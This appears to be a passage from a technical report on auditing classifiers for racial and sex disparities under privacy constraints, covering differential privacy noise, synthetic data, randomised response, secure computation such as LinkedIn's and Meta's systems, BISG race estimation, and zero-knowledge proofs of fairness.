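The table gives the share inside the interval, averaged over both datasets, small and large gaps, and three measures of fairness. For the last three rows, the auditor has individual records and the classifier's predictions.

| Change to the data | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the counts, full audit dataset | ε = 0.1: 95% | ε = 0.05: 84% | ε = 0.01: 40% |
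| Noise in the counts, 1,000 records | ε = 0.1: 18% | ε = 0.05: 12% | ε = 0.01: 4% |
| Smaller sample | 80% kept: 90% | 30% kept: 68% | 3% kept: 22% |
| Missing columns, out of 18 | 1 missing: 60% | 6 missing: 26% | 12 missing: 15% |
| Missing values in the disadvantaged group | 1% missing: 72% | 5% missing: 37% | 20% missing: 6% |

### Noisy tables of counts

The researchers added random noise with an average size of 1/ε people to each cell of the confusion matrices. They judge the results reliable down to about ε = 0.05 with more than 5,000 records, and down to about ε = 0.5 with 1,000.

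The figures for 1,000 records are much worse than that, largely because the sample is small. For the large gap in Georgia, about half of the estimates from 1,000 records at ε = 1 fell inside the baseline interval. Estimates from about 1,550 records fell inside it no more often, even without noise.

The claim about 5,000 records needs qualifying, because accuracy also depends on the privacy budget, ε. At ε = 0.05, only 45% of estimates of Georgia's large gap fell inside the interval, and 10% in New York. At ε = 0.5, the shares were 97% and 44%. An auditor working at ε = 0.05 would probably still see which group was worse off, but could easily misjudge the size of the gap. A regulator that has to compare the gap with a legal tolerance should ask for a budget closer to 0.5.

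### Why noise ruins some answers but not others

These results seem to conflict with the case of the compliance team that answers developers' questions about parity gaps. At ε = 1, the standard method would add noise averaging about 50 percentage points to a single gap, because the noise is set for the case where the minority has only two people.

The difference depends partly on where the noise is added. Suppose the lender publishes four counts: 5,400 approved and 3,600 refused applicants from the majority, and 500 of each from the minority. If one applicant's race changes, one count falls by one and another rises by one, however small the groups are. Noise with an average size of two people per count is therefore enough to hide anyone's race at ε = 1. (Hiding only whether someone is in the table, as Zaccour and colleagues do, takes half as much noise.) The regulator then calculates the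 gap in approval rates from the noisy counts, without using more of the privacy budget. If the minority's counts came out as 503 and 498, its approval rate would be 50.2% instead of 50%. The typical error in the gap is about 0.2 percentage points.

The error also grows with the number of models developers ask about. If they ask about ten, the ten tables share the privacy budget, so each count needs ten times as much noise and the typical error in each gap rises to 2 points. With 50 models it is about 10 points. With 400, as in Hamman and colleagues' larger experiment, the noise would average 800 people per count, while the lender has only 1,000 minority applicants. A regulator's basic audit avoids this problem because it needs only one table, for the classifier in use.

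Noise also matters less as groups grow. In a group of $n$ people, half of them approved, the noise typically shifts the approval rate by about $2/(\varepsilon n)$, while chance variation in who applied shifts it by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The two shifts are equal when $n = 16/\varepsilon^2$. At ε = 1 that is 16 people, so chance variation has the larger effect in any group that an auditor could sensibly study. At ε = 0.1 it is 1,600 people, and the noise has the larger effect for the lender's minority.

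Breaking the table down by age and sex as well as race requires no more noise per count, because each applicant still appears in only one cell. But the same noise distorts the approval rate more in a smaller cell. For the 100 minority women over 60 who apply in a year, the typical error in the approval rate would be about 2 percentage points at ε = 1 and about 20 at ε = 0.1.

### Fewer records, columns and details

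Under data protection law, organisations should share no more personal data than a purpose requires, and the simplest way to comply is to share fewer records. In the simulations, cutting the sample by 70% left an average of 68% of estimates inside the baseline interval. Small samples could also reverse the direction of the gap. When the true gap in Georgia was 7 points to the disadvantage of black defendants, white defendants appeared worse off in over 10% of samples of 1,000 and in 25% of samples of 500.

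Those two figures probably overstate the danger. By the usual sampling formula, chance would reverse a gap of that size in about 1% of samples of 1,000 and 5% of samples of 500. The simulations also added variation by retraining the classifier for each split of the data and resampling every sample. A regulator that draws one sample to audit one fixed classifier should be less likely to see the gap reversed.

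Removing columns doesn't change the measured parity gap if the company attaches the classifier's decisions first. It can make the audit unreliable if the auditor has to run the incomplete records through the classifier. Zaccour and colleagues tested this by removing columns one at a time, starting with the least important. The Georgia audit became unreliable after five to seven columns were removed, and the New York audit after two or three. Removing a single important column could also mislead the auditor, usually by making a large gap look smaller. An auditor who doesn't have a complete list of the classifier's inputs may not notice that columns are missing.

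Missing values cause a different error. The researchers deleted entries from the five most important columns, but only for the disadvantaged group, since such groups often have less complete records. The audit then exaggerated small real gaps and slightly understated large ones. An auditor should therefore check how complete each group's records are before interpreting a gap.

Auditors who trained a replica did about as well as those with the real classifier's predictions when both tested on the same number of people. But training the replica takes separate records, and in Georgia the auditor would have needed about 160% more records to get 90% of estimates inside the baseline interval. Replicas also consistently understated the large gaps, perhaps because the researchers built those gaps from the original classifier's predictions.

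A company may instead blur the details, for example by replacing exact ages with ranges. Blurring makes a file k-anonymous when every record shares its identifying details with at least $k-1$ others. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) tested this method and two stricter variants on American census data. As $k$ rose, gaps in how models treated men and women tended to widen, although the models treated similar individuals more alike. An auditor who runs blurred records through a lender's classifier could therefore blame the lender for a gap that the blurring helped create.

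All these measures protect the people in the audit dataset. A company can also protect past borrowers by training the classifier with differential privacy. In Georgia, this lowered the accuracy of one type of model from 67% to between 62% and 64%. Zaccour and colleagues could still audit such models, but they needed larger samples and every input column, including the unimportant ones.

### Synthetic records

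A synthetic dataset contains records of invented people. A program learns the patterns in the real records and generates new records that follow those patterns, so the auditor can analyse individual records without seeing anyone's real file. Consultancies and campaign groups have recommended synthetic data for audits.

Synthetic data performed worse than any other protection in Zaccour and colleagues' simulations. They produced 100 synthetic datasets with each of four generators. When the real gap was large, almost no estimates fell inside the baseline interval with any generator. Datasets from PrivBayes, a generator with a differential privacy guarantee, suggested equal treatment whether the real gap was small or large. PrivBayes did well on one measure, equal opportunity in the small-gap version of the Georgia audit, where over 80% of estimates fell inside the interval. This is weak evidence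 in its favour, because a method that always indicates equality will be right whenever there is little inequality.

The large gaps in these simulations were artificial, but Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, found a similar problem with unaltered data. They propose that an auditor would receive real records, immediately generate a synthetic version, delete the originals and use the synthetic version to test any later classifier. They tested this at ε = 1 on three datasets, comparing women with men. Each synthetic figure is an average over 100 generated datasets.

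| Dataset and type of classifier | Parity gap on real records (points) | Parity gap on synthetic records (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult census data, random forest | 19.3 | 1.1 |
| Adult census data, nearest neighbours | 17.2 | 0.5 |
| Adult census data, logistic regression | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| Diabetes patients, random forest | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Yuan and Wang call synthetic data a good approximation because the average difference across their six fairness measures was below 10 points for every classifier. That standard is far too loose for a regulator, because a classifier with a 19-point gap between women and men would pass almost any test on these synthetic records.

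A gap can disappear because their generator reproduces only the totals in each column, with some noise, and the relationships between selected pairs of columns. A file with ten columns has 45 pairs, and the generator keeps nine of them, chosen to link all the columns and capture the strongest relationships. If sex and income aren't a chosen pair, the synthetic data can connect them only through other columns, and the connection weakens at each step. Yuan and Wang report that the results improved when they set the generator to preserve the link between the protected attribute and the true outcome. An auditor who knows in advance which comparison matters can do that, but a noisy table of that comparison may then be simpler and more accurate.

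*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from using synthetic records to fill in a missing protected attribute. Suppose a lender knows its applicants' savings, occupations and loan outcomes but not their race, and a census shows the racial make-up of each occupation. The method generates synthetic applicants from the lender's file and assigns each a race at random, using the census proportions for their occupation. In tests on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets, most fairness measures were close to those calculated from the real data. In the Adult data, for example, the ratio between men's and women's approval rates was off by as little as 0.002. The method generally did better than a standard generator trained on the complete records, though it was less accurate for age in the German data.

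The tests were easier than a real audit would be. Ramineni and colleagues made their "internal" and "external" files by splitting one dataset, so both described the same population. In one of the Adult tests, the column that linked the files was family relationship, whose categories "husband" and "wife" reveal many people's sex.

The method also assumes that among applicants with the same occupation, race is unrelated to anything else about them. Suppose minority nurses have less in savings than other nurses, and the lender refuses more of them as a result. The synthetic file assigns race among nurses without regard to savings, so it would show the lender approving minority nurses at the same rate as other nurses. It can reveal only the part of a racial gap that comes from differences between occupations. Ramineni and colleagues suggest that future work could calculate the range of gaps consistent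 with the two files, which would be more useful to a regulator than a single figure that depends on this assumption.

For any synthetic data generator, the average error is a poor measure of the effect on a minority. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tests this better by measuring, separately for four groups, how much worse a classifier performs when trained on synthetic instead of real census data.

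### Randomised response

Noisy tables and synthetic data require someone to hold everyone's true race. Randomised response avoids this by making each applicant's answer deliberately false with a known probability, so nobody who reads the file can be sure of any one person's group. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, worked out how to audit a classifier with such answers.

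With two groups, each person reports the truth with probability

$$\pi=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

At ε ≈ 1.1, each applicant reports their true group with probability 75% and the other group otherwise, perhaps using an app that makes the random choice. If the lender's 10,000 applicants did this, an average of 750 of the 1,000 minority applicants and 2,250 of the 9,000 majority applicants would be recorded as minority. Only a quarter of those 3,000 people would actually belong to the minority, so a thief who stole the records could raise their estimate of the probability that a given applicant is in the minority from 10% to at most 25%.

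The recorded groups also make the lender look much fairer than it is. The lender approved 57.5% of the 3,000 people recorded as minority, made up of 375 applicants who were actually minority and 1,350 who were majority. It approved 59.6% of the other 7,000, so the gap appears to be 2.1 percentage points instead of the true 10.

Because the auditor knows how often the answers are false, it can reverse the distortion:

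$$\text{true count}=\frac{\text{recorded count}-(1-\pi)\times\text{total}}{2\pi-1}.$$

This gives (3,000 − 0.25 × 10,000) ÷ 0.5 = 1,000 minority applicants, of whom (1,725 − 0.25 × 5,900) ÷ 0.5 = 500 were approved. The minority's approval rate is therefore 50% and the majority's is 5,400 ÷ 9,000 = 60%, so the auditor has recovered the 10-point gap without learning anyone's race.

The number of false answers varies by chance, and the correction doubles the resulting error. For this lender the 95% margin of error is about ±9 points, even though the auditor has every applicant's file. The typical error is about 4.8 points, compared with 0.2 for a noisy table at a similar ε. Reducing the margin to ±3 points would take about 100,000 applicants. More categories increase the error, since with five ethnic groups and the same ε only 43% of people would report their true group. In Mozannar and colleagues'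 error bound for equalized odds, the penalty for privacy grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon^2$ when ε is small.

Under randomised response, a classifier that doesn't use the recorded group as an input provably has exactly equal rates for the recorded groups if and only if it has equal rates for the true ones. A classifier that does use the recorded group can appear fair across the recorded groups while discriminating against the true ones. Correcting for the randomised answers also depends on applicants following the randomisation rule. If many minority applicants distrusted the lender and always reported that they belonged to the majority, the auditor would get the wrong answer and couldn't detect the error from the data. Randomised response suits a large national survey better than an audit of one medium-sized lender.

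### Letting the company run the audit queries

Social media companies already hold detailed user profiles, so an auditor could leave the records with the company and ask it to do the calculation. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, designed such a procedure for the programs that score how relevant a post or advertisement is to each user. Earlier research had found that Facebook's program skewed the delivery of job advertisements by sex and race, even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience.

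An audit of a job advertisement would work as follows.

1. The auditor recruits volunteers whose sex and qualifications it knows, and uploads the advertisement with one list of qualified women and one of qualified men.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each person on the lists.
3. It counts how many people in each list received each score, adds noise averaging 1/ε people to every count, and returns the noisy counts.
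4. The auditor checks whether qualified women and men received similar scores.

The noise protects users' privacy, since relevance scores can reveal personal information. For example, a high score for an advertisement about disability benefits suggests that the user is disabled or cares for someone who is. The auditor also never sees the program, which protects the platform's trade secrets.

Imana and colleagues calculated how many more people such an audit needs because of the noise. Their example has two groups and 100 possible scores, and the auditor wants 95% confidence that no score's frequency differs between the groups by more than 20 percentage points. The audit needs 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it, or 4.17 times as many. The factor is about 4 for most realistic settings and never exceeds 6.34.

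Most of this increase comes from the method of proof. To keep the mathematics simple, Imana and colleagues set aside half of the permitted error for the noise. This halves the sampling error allowed, which requires four times as many people. The result holds for any ε above 0.1, but at ε = 1 the noise averages only one person per count, so a much smaller allowance is enough. Setting aside less for noise lowers the requirement in the same example to about 650 people per group.

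The choice of tolerance affects the number of volunteers needed more than the noise does. A 20-point difference is large, and detecting a 5-point difference would require 16 times as many people. By the same formulas, that is about 7,200 volunteers per group without noise and 30,000 with it.

Repeated audits reduce accuracy further. If the auditor tests 20 advertisements on the same volunteers, the 20 sets of counts must share one privacy budget, and Imana and colleagues leave open how to divide it and when to renew it. They had not tried the procedure with a platform, but a similar arrangement has since worked in practice. Zaccour and colleagues describe a 2024 project in which outside auditors examined recommendation systems, including LinkedIn's, through a tool that returned only differentially private totals.

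The auditor also has to trust that the platform used its real program and reported the counts honestly. Imana and colleagues think that legal penalties would deter most cheating, and cite the penalties Volkswagen faced for evading emissions rules. Penalties do less to prevent mistakes. Facebook once accidentally gave outside researchers faulty data, which undermined the studies that relied on it.

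The procedure protects volunteers from the auditor better than from the platform. Imana and colleagues say one advantage is that platforms wouldn't have to collect data on sensitive characteristics. But the auditor uploads each group as a separate list, and a platform that receives two lists of its own users could often work out which one contains the women. If the lists were divided by race or disability, the platform could learn characteristics it had never collected.

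## Can disparities be measured without any one party seeing all the data?

A lender and a regulator can use secure computation to calculate a parity gap together without the lender seeing anyone's race or the regulator seeing any individual lending decision. Secure computation is cryptography that lets parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data. The field grew out of Andrew Yao's 1982 puzzle about how two millionaires could find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. LinkedIn now uses secure computation to look for racial disparities in its ranking systems. Cryptography does not solve the harder problems, which are that nobody has recorded most people's race and that the result will be wrong if someone enters false data.

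### Splitting each person's race into two numbers

Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, designed a procedure for a company and a regulator. Each applicant's web browser picks a random number $r$, sends it to the regulator, and sends $z-r$ to the company, where $z$ is 1 for the minority and 0 for the majority. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so neither number alone reveals the applicant's group. The table shows three approved applicants, with a limit of 1,000.

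| Applicant | $z$ | Regulator's number | Lender's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 738 | 263 |
| Second | 0 | 415 | 585 |
| Third | 1 | 92 | 909 |
| Total | 2 | 245 | 757 |

The regulator and the lender each add up their own column and exchange only the totals. The two totals add up to 1,002, which wraps around to 2, so two of the approved applicants belong to the minority. With a higher limit, the lender with 10,000 applicants could repeat this for the 5,900 it approved and then for all its applicants, and learn that it approved 500 of 1,000 minority applicants.

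This shortcut works only if both sides know who was approved. In Kilbertus and colleagues' procedure, the regulator has the applicants' other details and the company keeps its classifier secret, so the two sides must also run the classifier in encrypted form. To keep this manageable, the researchers used linear classifiers and compared the groups' average raw scores as a stand-in for the ratio of approval rates. On a laptop, the check took between 0.25 and 0.83 seconds for datasets of 512 to 65,536 people, excluding some preparation that can be done in advance. Training a fair classifier in encrypted form took between one minute and almost two hours.

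A company could pass the check and then use a different classifier. To discourage this, the regulator keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved classifier. The fingerprint doesn't reveal how the classifier works. A rejected applicant can ask the regulator to run her details through the approved classifier and see whether the decision matches. The company gets caught only if someone challenges a decision on which the two classifiers differ, and most rejected applicants have no reason to suspect a switch.

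The regulator still sees everyone's income and debts. Kilbertus and colleagues note that applicants could split each of those figures into two numbers as well, but this would take about twice the computing time and the regulator could no longer check that the figures were correct.

### Estimating race from surnames and addresses

Applicants in that design have to state their race, even though nobody can read the answer. LinkedIn has such answers for only about 6% of its American members, who volunteered them in a survey, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. For other members it uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the method common among American lenders. BISG combines two census tables. One gives the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group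 that lives in each postal area. The probability that someone with surname $s$ in area $g$ belongs to group $r$ is

$$\Pr(r\mid s,g)=\frac{\Pr(r\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}\Pr(r'\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r')}.$$

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are black. Her postal area is home to one in 10,000 white Americans and four in 10,000 black Americans. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for black, so the probability that she is black is 1.6/2.2, or 73%. Location can outweigh a surname. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by LinkedIn researchers, gives sample estimates in which a person called Johnson with a Puerto Rican ZIP code has an 89% chance of being Hispanic.

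The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. That is wrong if, for example, Asian Americans named Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Koreatown in Los Angeles. BISG is also less accurate for younger people, and the six categories LinkedIn uses do not include one for people of Middle Eastern descent. When LinkedIn compared the estimates with its survey, adding first names hardly helped. Leaving out addresses slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups.

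BISG would be hard to copy in Europe. Osoba and colleagues point out that EU countries lack a shared set of ethnic categories, and that the relevant distinctions, such as migration status, religion or Roma descent, vary between them.

### How estimated race distorts a gap

An auditor can assign each person to a group when their probability of belonging to it exceeds 50%, as Meta does. LinkedIn instead counts people fractionally, so the applicant above would add 0.73 to the black group and 0.27 to the white one. Either method can give the wrong gap between groups even if every probability is right. Osoba and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2019) and Kallus and colleagues (2022) on this bias.

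Suppose the lender's applicants come from two areas. In area A, 700 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority, and in area B, 300 of 9,000 do. An estimate based on area alone would correctly give each applicant in A a 70% chance of belonging to the minority, and each applicant in B a 3.3% chance.

| The lender's behaviour | True gap (points) | Fractional counting | Assignment at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
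| Approves 50% of the minority and 60% of the majority in both areas | 10.0 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Approves 40% of everyone in A and 60% of everyone in B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 |

In the first case the lender approves 530 people in A and 5,370 in B. Fractional counting credits the minority with 70% of the approvals in A and 3.3% of those in B, or 550 approvals instead of 500. It assumes that neighbours all have the same chance of approval, so it misses any difference between them. In the second case that assumption holds and fractional counting is exact, but assignment at 50% exaggerates the gap because it compares the two areas instead of the two groups.

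For fractional counting with accurate probabilities, the error is

$$\text{estimated gap}-\text{true gap}=\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(A,Y\mid Z)]}{p(1-p)},$$

where $A$ is 1 for minority applicants, $Y$ is 1 for approval, $Z$ is the information behind the estimate and $p$ is the minority's share of applicants. If a lender refuses minority applicants more often than majority applicants with the same surname and address, the covariance is negative and the method understates the gap. It is therefore least reliable for direct discrimination.

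The auditor can't correct this without more data. In the first case, the numbers for each area are consistent with anywhere from 230 to 830 minority applicants being approved, so the true gap could be anything from 40 points against the minority to 27 points in its favour. How much real surnames narrow this range depends on how well they separate the groups.

### Is the estimate itself an intrusion?

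People who never told a company their race may object to the company guessing it, even if nobody else sees the guess. Badrinarayanan and colleagues explain that LinkedIn rejected a method based on members' stated affiliations partly because it didn't want to infer a race and assign it to anyone. LinkedIn's system calculates probabilities for each test, never saves them to disk and lets members opt out.

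Keeping the estimates secret solves only part of the problem. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can run the public formula. A stolen list of estimates would therefore tell a determined thief little new. The greater danger is that a company keeps an estimate and uses it, or treats a wrong one as fact. LinkedIn's approach deals with that fairly well. The opt-out also helps, but only if members know about it.

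### LinkedIn's system step by step

LinkedIn divides the work between two of its own teams. The responsible AI team holds members' ID numbers and race probabilities. The product team, which runs the ranking system under test, holds ID numbers and the system's results.

1. The AI team prepares the race table. It applies randomised response to the survey answers, which changes about 5% of them. It also lowers very high probabilities by a random amount, so that nobody can tell a survey answer from a confident estimate.
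2. It scrambles the ID numbers with one secret key and encrypts the probabilities with another. It sends this table to the product team and deletes its own readable copy.
3. The product team scrambles the ID numbers again with its own key, shuffles the rows and sends the table back.
4. The product team scrambles the ID numbers in its own file, encrypts the results and sends that file too.
5. The AI team applies its key to the ID numbers in the second file. Scrambling amounts to raising a number to a secret power, and $(m^a)^b=(m^b)^a$, so each member now has the same code in both files. The team matches the rows and deletes the codes.
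6. It decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have ID numbers attached. It then multiplies each encrypted result by the probabilities and adds up the products for each group.
7. The product team decrypts these group totals and calculates the averages.

The sixth step relies on additive homomorphic encryption, which lets someone without the key add encrypted numbers or multiply them by a known number. The owner of the key can then decrypt the correct total. If the lender used this system, each approval would be an encrypted 1, and approving the applicant with a 73% chance of being black would add an encrypted 0.73 to the count of approved black applicants.

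Division doesn't work on encrypted numbers, so the AI team calculates the top and bottom of each fraction separately and multiplies both by the same random number before giving them to the product team. If the true figures were 500 approvals among 1,000 people and the random number were 37, the product team would see 18,500 and 37,000. It could work out the 50% approval rate but not the size of the group. Both teams keep their keys only in memory and destroy them when the session ends.

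To allow for chance, the system repeats the calculation on about 1,000 random resamples of the rows and derives a confidence interval for each group. It reports a disparity only if the intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise estimates, this requires a difference about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary significance test at the same level would.

### What LinkedIn found

Osoba and colleagues first tested the encrypted calculation on 40,000 invented queries for which they knew the correct answers. It was accurate to within 0.0003 on differences of up to 0.78, so the encryption added little error. But they had made race unrelated to the outcomes in the invented data, so the test didn't measure the bias from using estimated race.

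A comparison on real members provides a weak check of the system's estimates. The system estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of black members held senior roles, a gap of 1.4 percentage points. A separate LinkedIn analysis of only survey respondents had put the shares at 34.6% and 33.4%, a gap of 1.2 points.

The researchers then measured two ranking systems in use, the first of which ranks members. They compared neighbours in each ranked list to see whether the lower-ranked person had turned out to be more relevant than the one above. If this happened consistently when only the lower-ranked person came from a historically marginalised group, the system would be ranking that group too low. They found no significant sign of this in the top six ranks. However, they had merged black, Hispanic and Native American members into one category to get enough pairs, so they could have missed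 unfairness towards one of the three.

The second system recommends items to members, and the test compared the quality of its recommendations across six racial or ethnic groups. The groups' confidence intervals all overlapped, but every group scored below 80% of the system's score on its full test data. This is probably because the test excluded members outside the United States and in some states with stricter privacy laws, so the people in it were not typical of the system's users.

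These results make large disparities less likely, but they don't rule out moderate ones. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that members with uncertain race estimates pull measured gaps towards zero, and the strict overlap rule makes gaps even harder to detect.

### What would change if one party were a regulator?

Both teams work for LinkedIn, so executives could order them to combine their files or change the software. The system therefore protects members from curious employees and careless storage more than from LinkedIn itself. A regulator in the AI team's place would be a real check on the company, but the procedure would need several changes.

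The regulator would first need to match its records with the company's. LinkedIn's teams share one set of ID numbers, but a lender and a regulator might have only names and addresses. Scrambling turns "Smith" and "Smyth" into unrelated codes, so a small spelling difference would drop a person from the audit. These losses can differ by race. When Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers of black and white people to Meta, the accounts that Meta matched were about 43% black and 57% white.

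Privacy would also depend on trusting the regulator to delete its race table. A regulator that secretly kept it could recognise many rows after the matching step, because surnames and addresses produce distinctive sets of six probabilities. It would learn who was in the company's file, but not what the company had decided about them.

In LinkedIn's design, the company would decrypt the final totals, so the regulator would have to trust it to report them honestly. In a variant, the party doing the sums disguises the totals before the company decrypts them and removes the disguise afterwards, so the company doesn't learn the result. The company could still send back altered numbers, so the regulator would want proof that it had decrypted the totals correctly.

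Osoba and colleagues report that testing and debugging the exchange between the two teams also cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable system run by one team.

### Airbnb and Meta

Two other American companies measure racial disparities with some separation of data, and they involve outsiders more than LinkedIn does.

| System | Who holds the outcomes | Where race comes from | What outsiders can check |
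|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's system | Product team | Survey and BISG, handled by another LinkedIn team | Published methods and findings |
| Airbnb's Project Lighthouse | Airbnb | Estimates by an outside research partner | The partner takes part, but relies on Airbnb's booking records |
| Meta's Variance Reduction System | Meta | BISG, run by Meta | A reviewer sees totals for each advertisement, and anyone can buy test advertisements |

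Project Lighthouse compares how often hosts accept bookings from guests of different perceived races. Perceived race is a sensible measure because hosts who discriminate react to a guest's name or photograph. Airbnb encrypts the data it exchanges with its partner and makes the records k-anonymous. It also requires each set of records with the same identifying details to contain several different sensitive values. Otherwise, anyone who knew which set a guest was in could learn the guest's race. Osoba and colleagues still described Lighthouse in the present tense in 2026, but the only source they cited for it was a 2020 Airbnb publication.

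Meta built its system because the US Justice Department sued it in June 2022, accusing it of showing housing advertisements in a discriminatory way. The two sides settled within days. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* records a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. Meta also agreed to reduce the difference, or variance, between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who actually see it. For example, if men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, weighted by how many advertisements they normally see, and women receive 60% of an advertisement's showings, the variance is 10%. The system adjusts Meta's automatic bids to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one.

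The outside reviewer is Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. Among housing advertisements shown more than 1,000 times, 95.1% had a variance of at most 10% by sex (the target was 91.7%), and 85.5% had a variance of at most 10% by estimated race (the target was 81.0%). Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's exactly.

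That match shows only that Meta applied the formula correctly to its own totals. Guidehouse didn't have data on individual users, so it tested the method on invented data. The settlement seems to entitle Guidehouse to more data, though. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta must provide any information necessary to verify compliance, and the court settles disputes about which information that includes.

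Meta also adds noise to the totals. Imana and colleagues object that Meta can then blame the noise for any discrepancy a reviewer finds, and that the noise protects race estimates anyone could compute. The second objection goes too far, since Badrinarayanan and colleagues explain that the noise also hides who saw an advertisement, which isn't public. The first is stronger, particularly if the reviewer doesn't know how much noise there is. Imana and colleagues say that Meta's documentation doesn't include the privacy budget and that the auditor doesn't receive it either, but Guidehouse reports that a 2023 agreement defines the settings.

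Outsiders have learned more by buying advertisements. Imana and colleagues used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build audiences with only black people from some parts of the state and only white people from others. Meta reports where people saw an advertisement, so the researchers could infer race from location. The researchers ran the same advertisements with and without Meta's system and found that it did reduce variance, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

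They also criticise the measure itself, as does Upturn (2025), an advocacy group. The settlement's measure counts how many times an advertisement is shown, not how many people see it, and neither encryption nor careful review would correct that. In Upturn's example, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless it was extended, Meta no longer has to send compliance reports under the settlement. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest from October 2024 and updated that December.

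### What secure computation leaves open

Secure computation hides the inputs, but the result can still reveal an input, just as exact parity gaps can. In LinkedIn's system, the product team supplies the values to be averaged. It could enter 1 for a single member and 0 for everyone else, then work out that member's race probabilities from the group averages and rough group sizes. LinkedIn tries to prevent this with rules that require approval for each new measurement, set minimum population sizes and ban certain tests.

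For most members, such a trick would reveal only a BISG estimate. It could reveal more about survey respondents, whose answers are randomly changed to give them modest protection. The privacy budget is 4.5, so one altered answer could raise someone's suspicion about a respondent from 10% to about 91%. LinkedIn also avoids storing the altered answers, so each run presumably draws new random changes. If so, someone who could see the results of several runs could partly average out the changes. A regulator using this kind of system should also add noise to the published result and set one privacy budget for all the runs.

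The parties may also supply false data. A lender could change some refusals to approvals before encrypting them, and a regulator that can't read individual rows is less likely to notice. The regulator could ask a random sample of applicants what decision they received and check their answers against the lender's encrypted entries, if the lender had to reveal those entries. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a company ran a particular classifier correctly, but not that the records it used were true.

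Finally, the parties can collude. In Kilbertus and colleagues' design, a lender and a regulator that shared their files could learn an applicant's race by adding two numbers. A regulator investigating a lender has little reason to collude with it, but a thief who broke into both organisations could do the same. Applicants could instead split each answer among three organisations, so that any two of them together would still learn nothing, but this would require more computing and another organisation to help run the system.

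## Can a company prove its classifier fair without opening it?

A company can prove that its classifier's parity gap on a given set of people is small while keeping the classifier secret, by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Nobody has to inspect the training data either. But the proof covers only the data the company computed it on, so auditors have to keep finding new records about real people.

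### Committing to a model and proving a claim about it

The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code that stops it from swapping the classifier after the audit. To make the code, the lender combines the file containing its classifier with a long random number and runs both through a one-way function. Nobody can work back from the code to the classifier, and the lender can't find a different classifier that produces the same code. Without the random number, a competitor who had guessed the lender's formula could check the guess by computing its code.

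The lender then proves a statement about what is in the envelope. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of someone who proves that their income is below the $30,000 limit for a benefit without revealing it. For a classifier, software rewrites the calculation as additions and multiplications and encodes the steps in a polynomial. The lender commits to the polynomial, and the auditor asks for its value at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a false calculation almost always fails the check. With a degree of one million and $2^{128}$ possible points, it would pass a single check less than once in $10^{32}$ attempts. The lender also mixes in random values so that its answers reveal nothing about the model.

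*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how these tools fit together in an audit. For the lender, the steps would be as follows.

1. The lender commits to its classifier.
2. It proves to the auditor that the committed classifier has a parity gap of at most, say, 5 points on an audit dataset.
3. The auditor signs the commitment.
4. With each later decision, the lender sends the applicant a proof that the classifier in the signed commitment produced it from her details.

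In Kilbertus and colleagues' design, a company that switched classifiers would be caught only if a rejected applicant asked the regulator to check. Here every decision comes with a proof, which an applicant's software could check automatically. But the proof doesn't cover steps outside the classifier, such as a manual review or a minimum income rule. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that researchers have concentrated on proving individual predictions and have done much less work on proofs for training and data preparation.

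### FairZK's limit on unfairness

The direct way to prove a parity gap is to prove every decision the classifier makes on the audit dataset, then prove the comparison between groups. In *FAIRZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this on a laptop for a three-layer neural network and 45,222 American census records in 40 seconds, or just under a millisecond per person. The time grows with the size of the network and the dataset, and the result holds only for the audit dataset.

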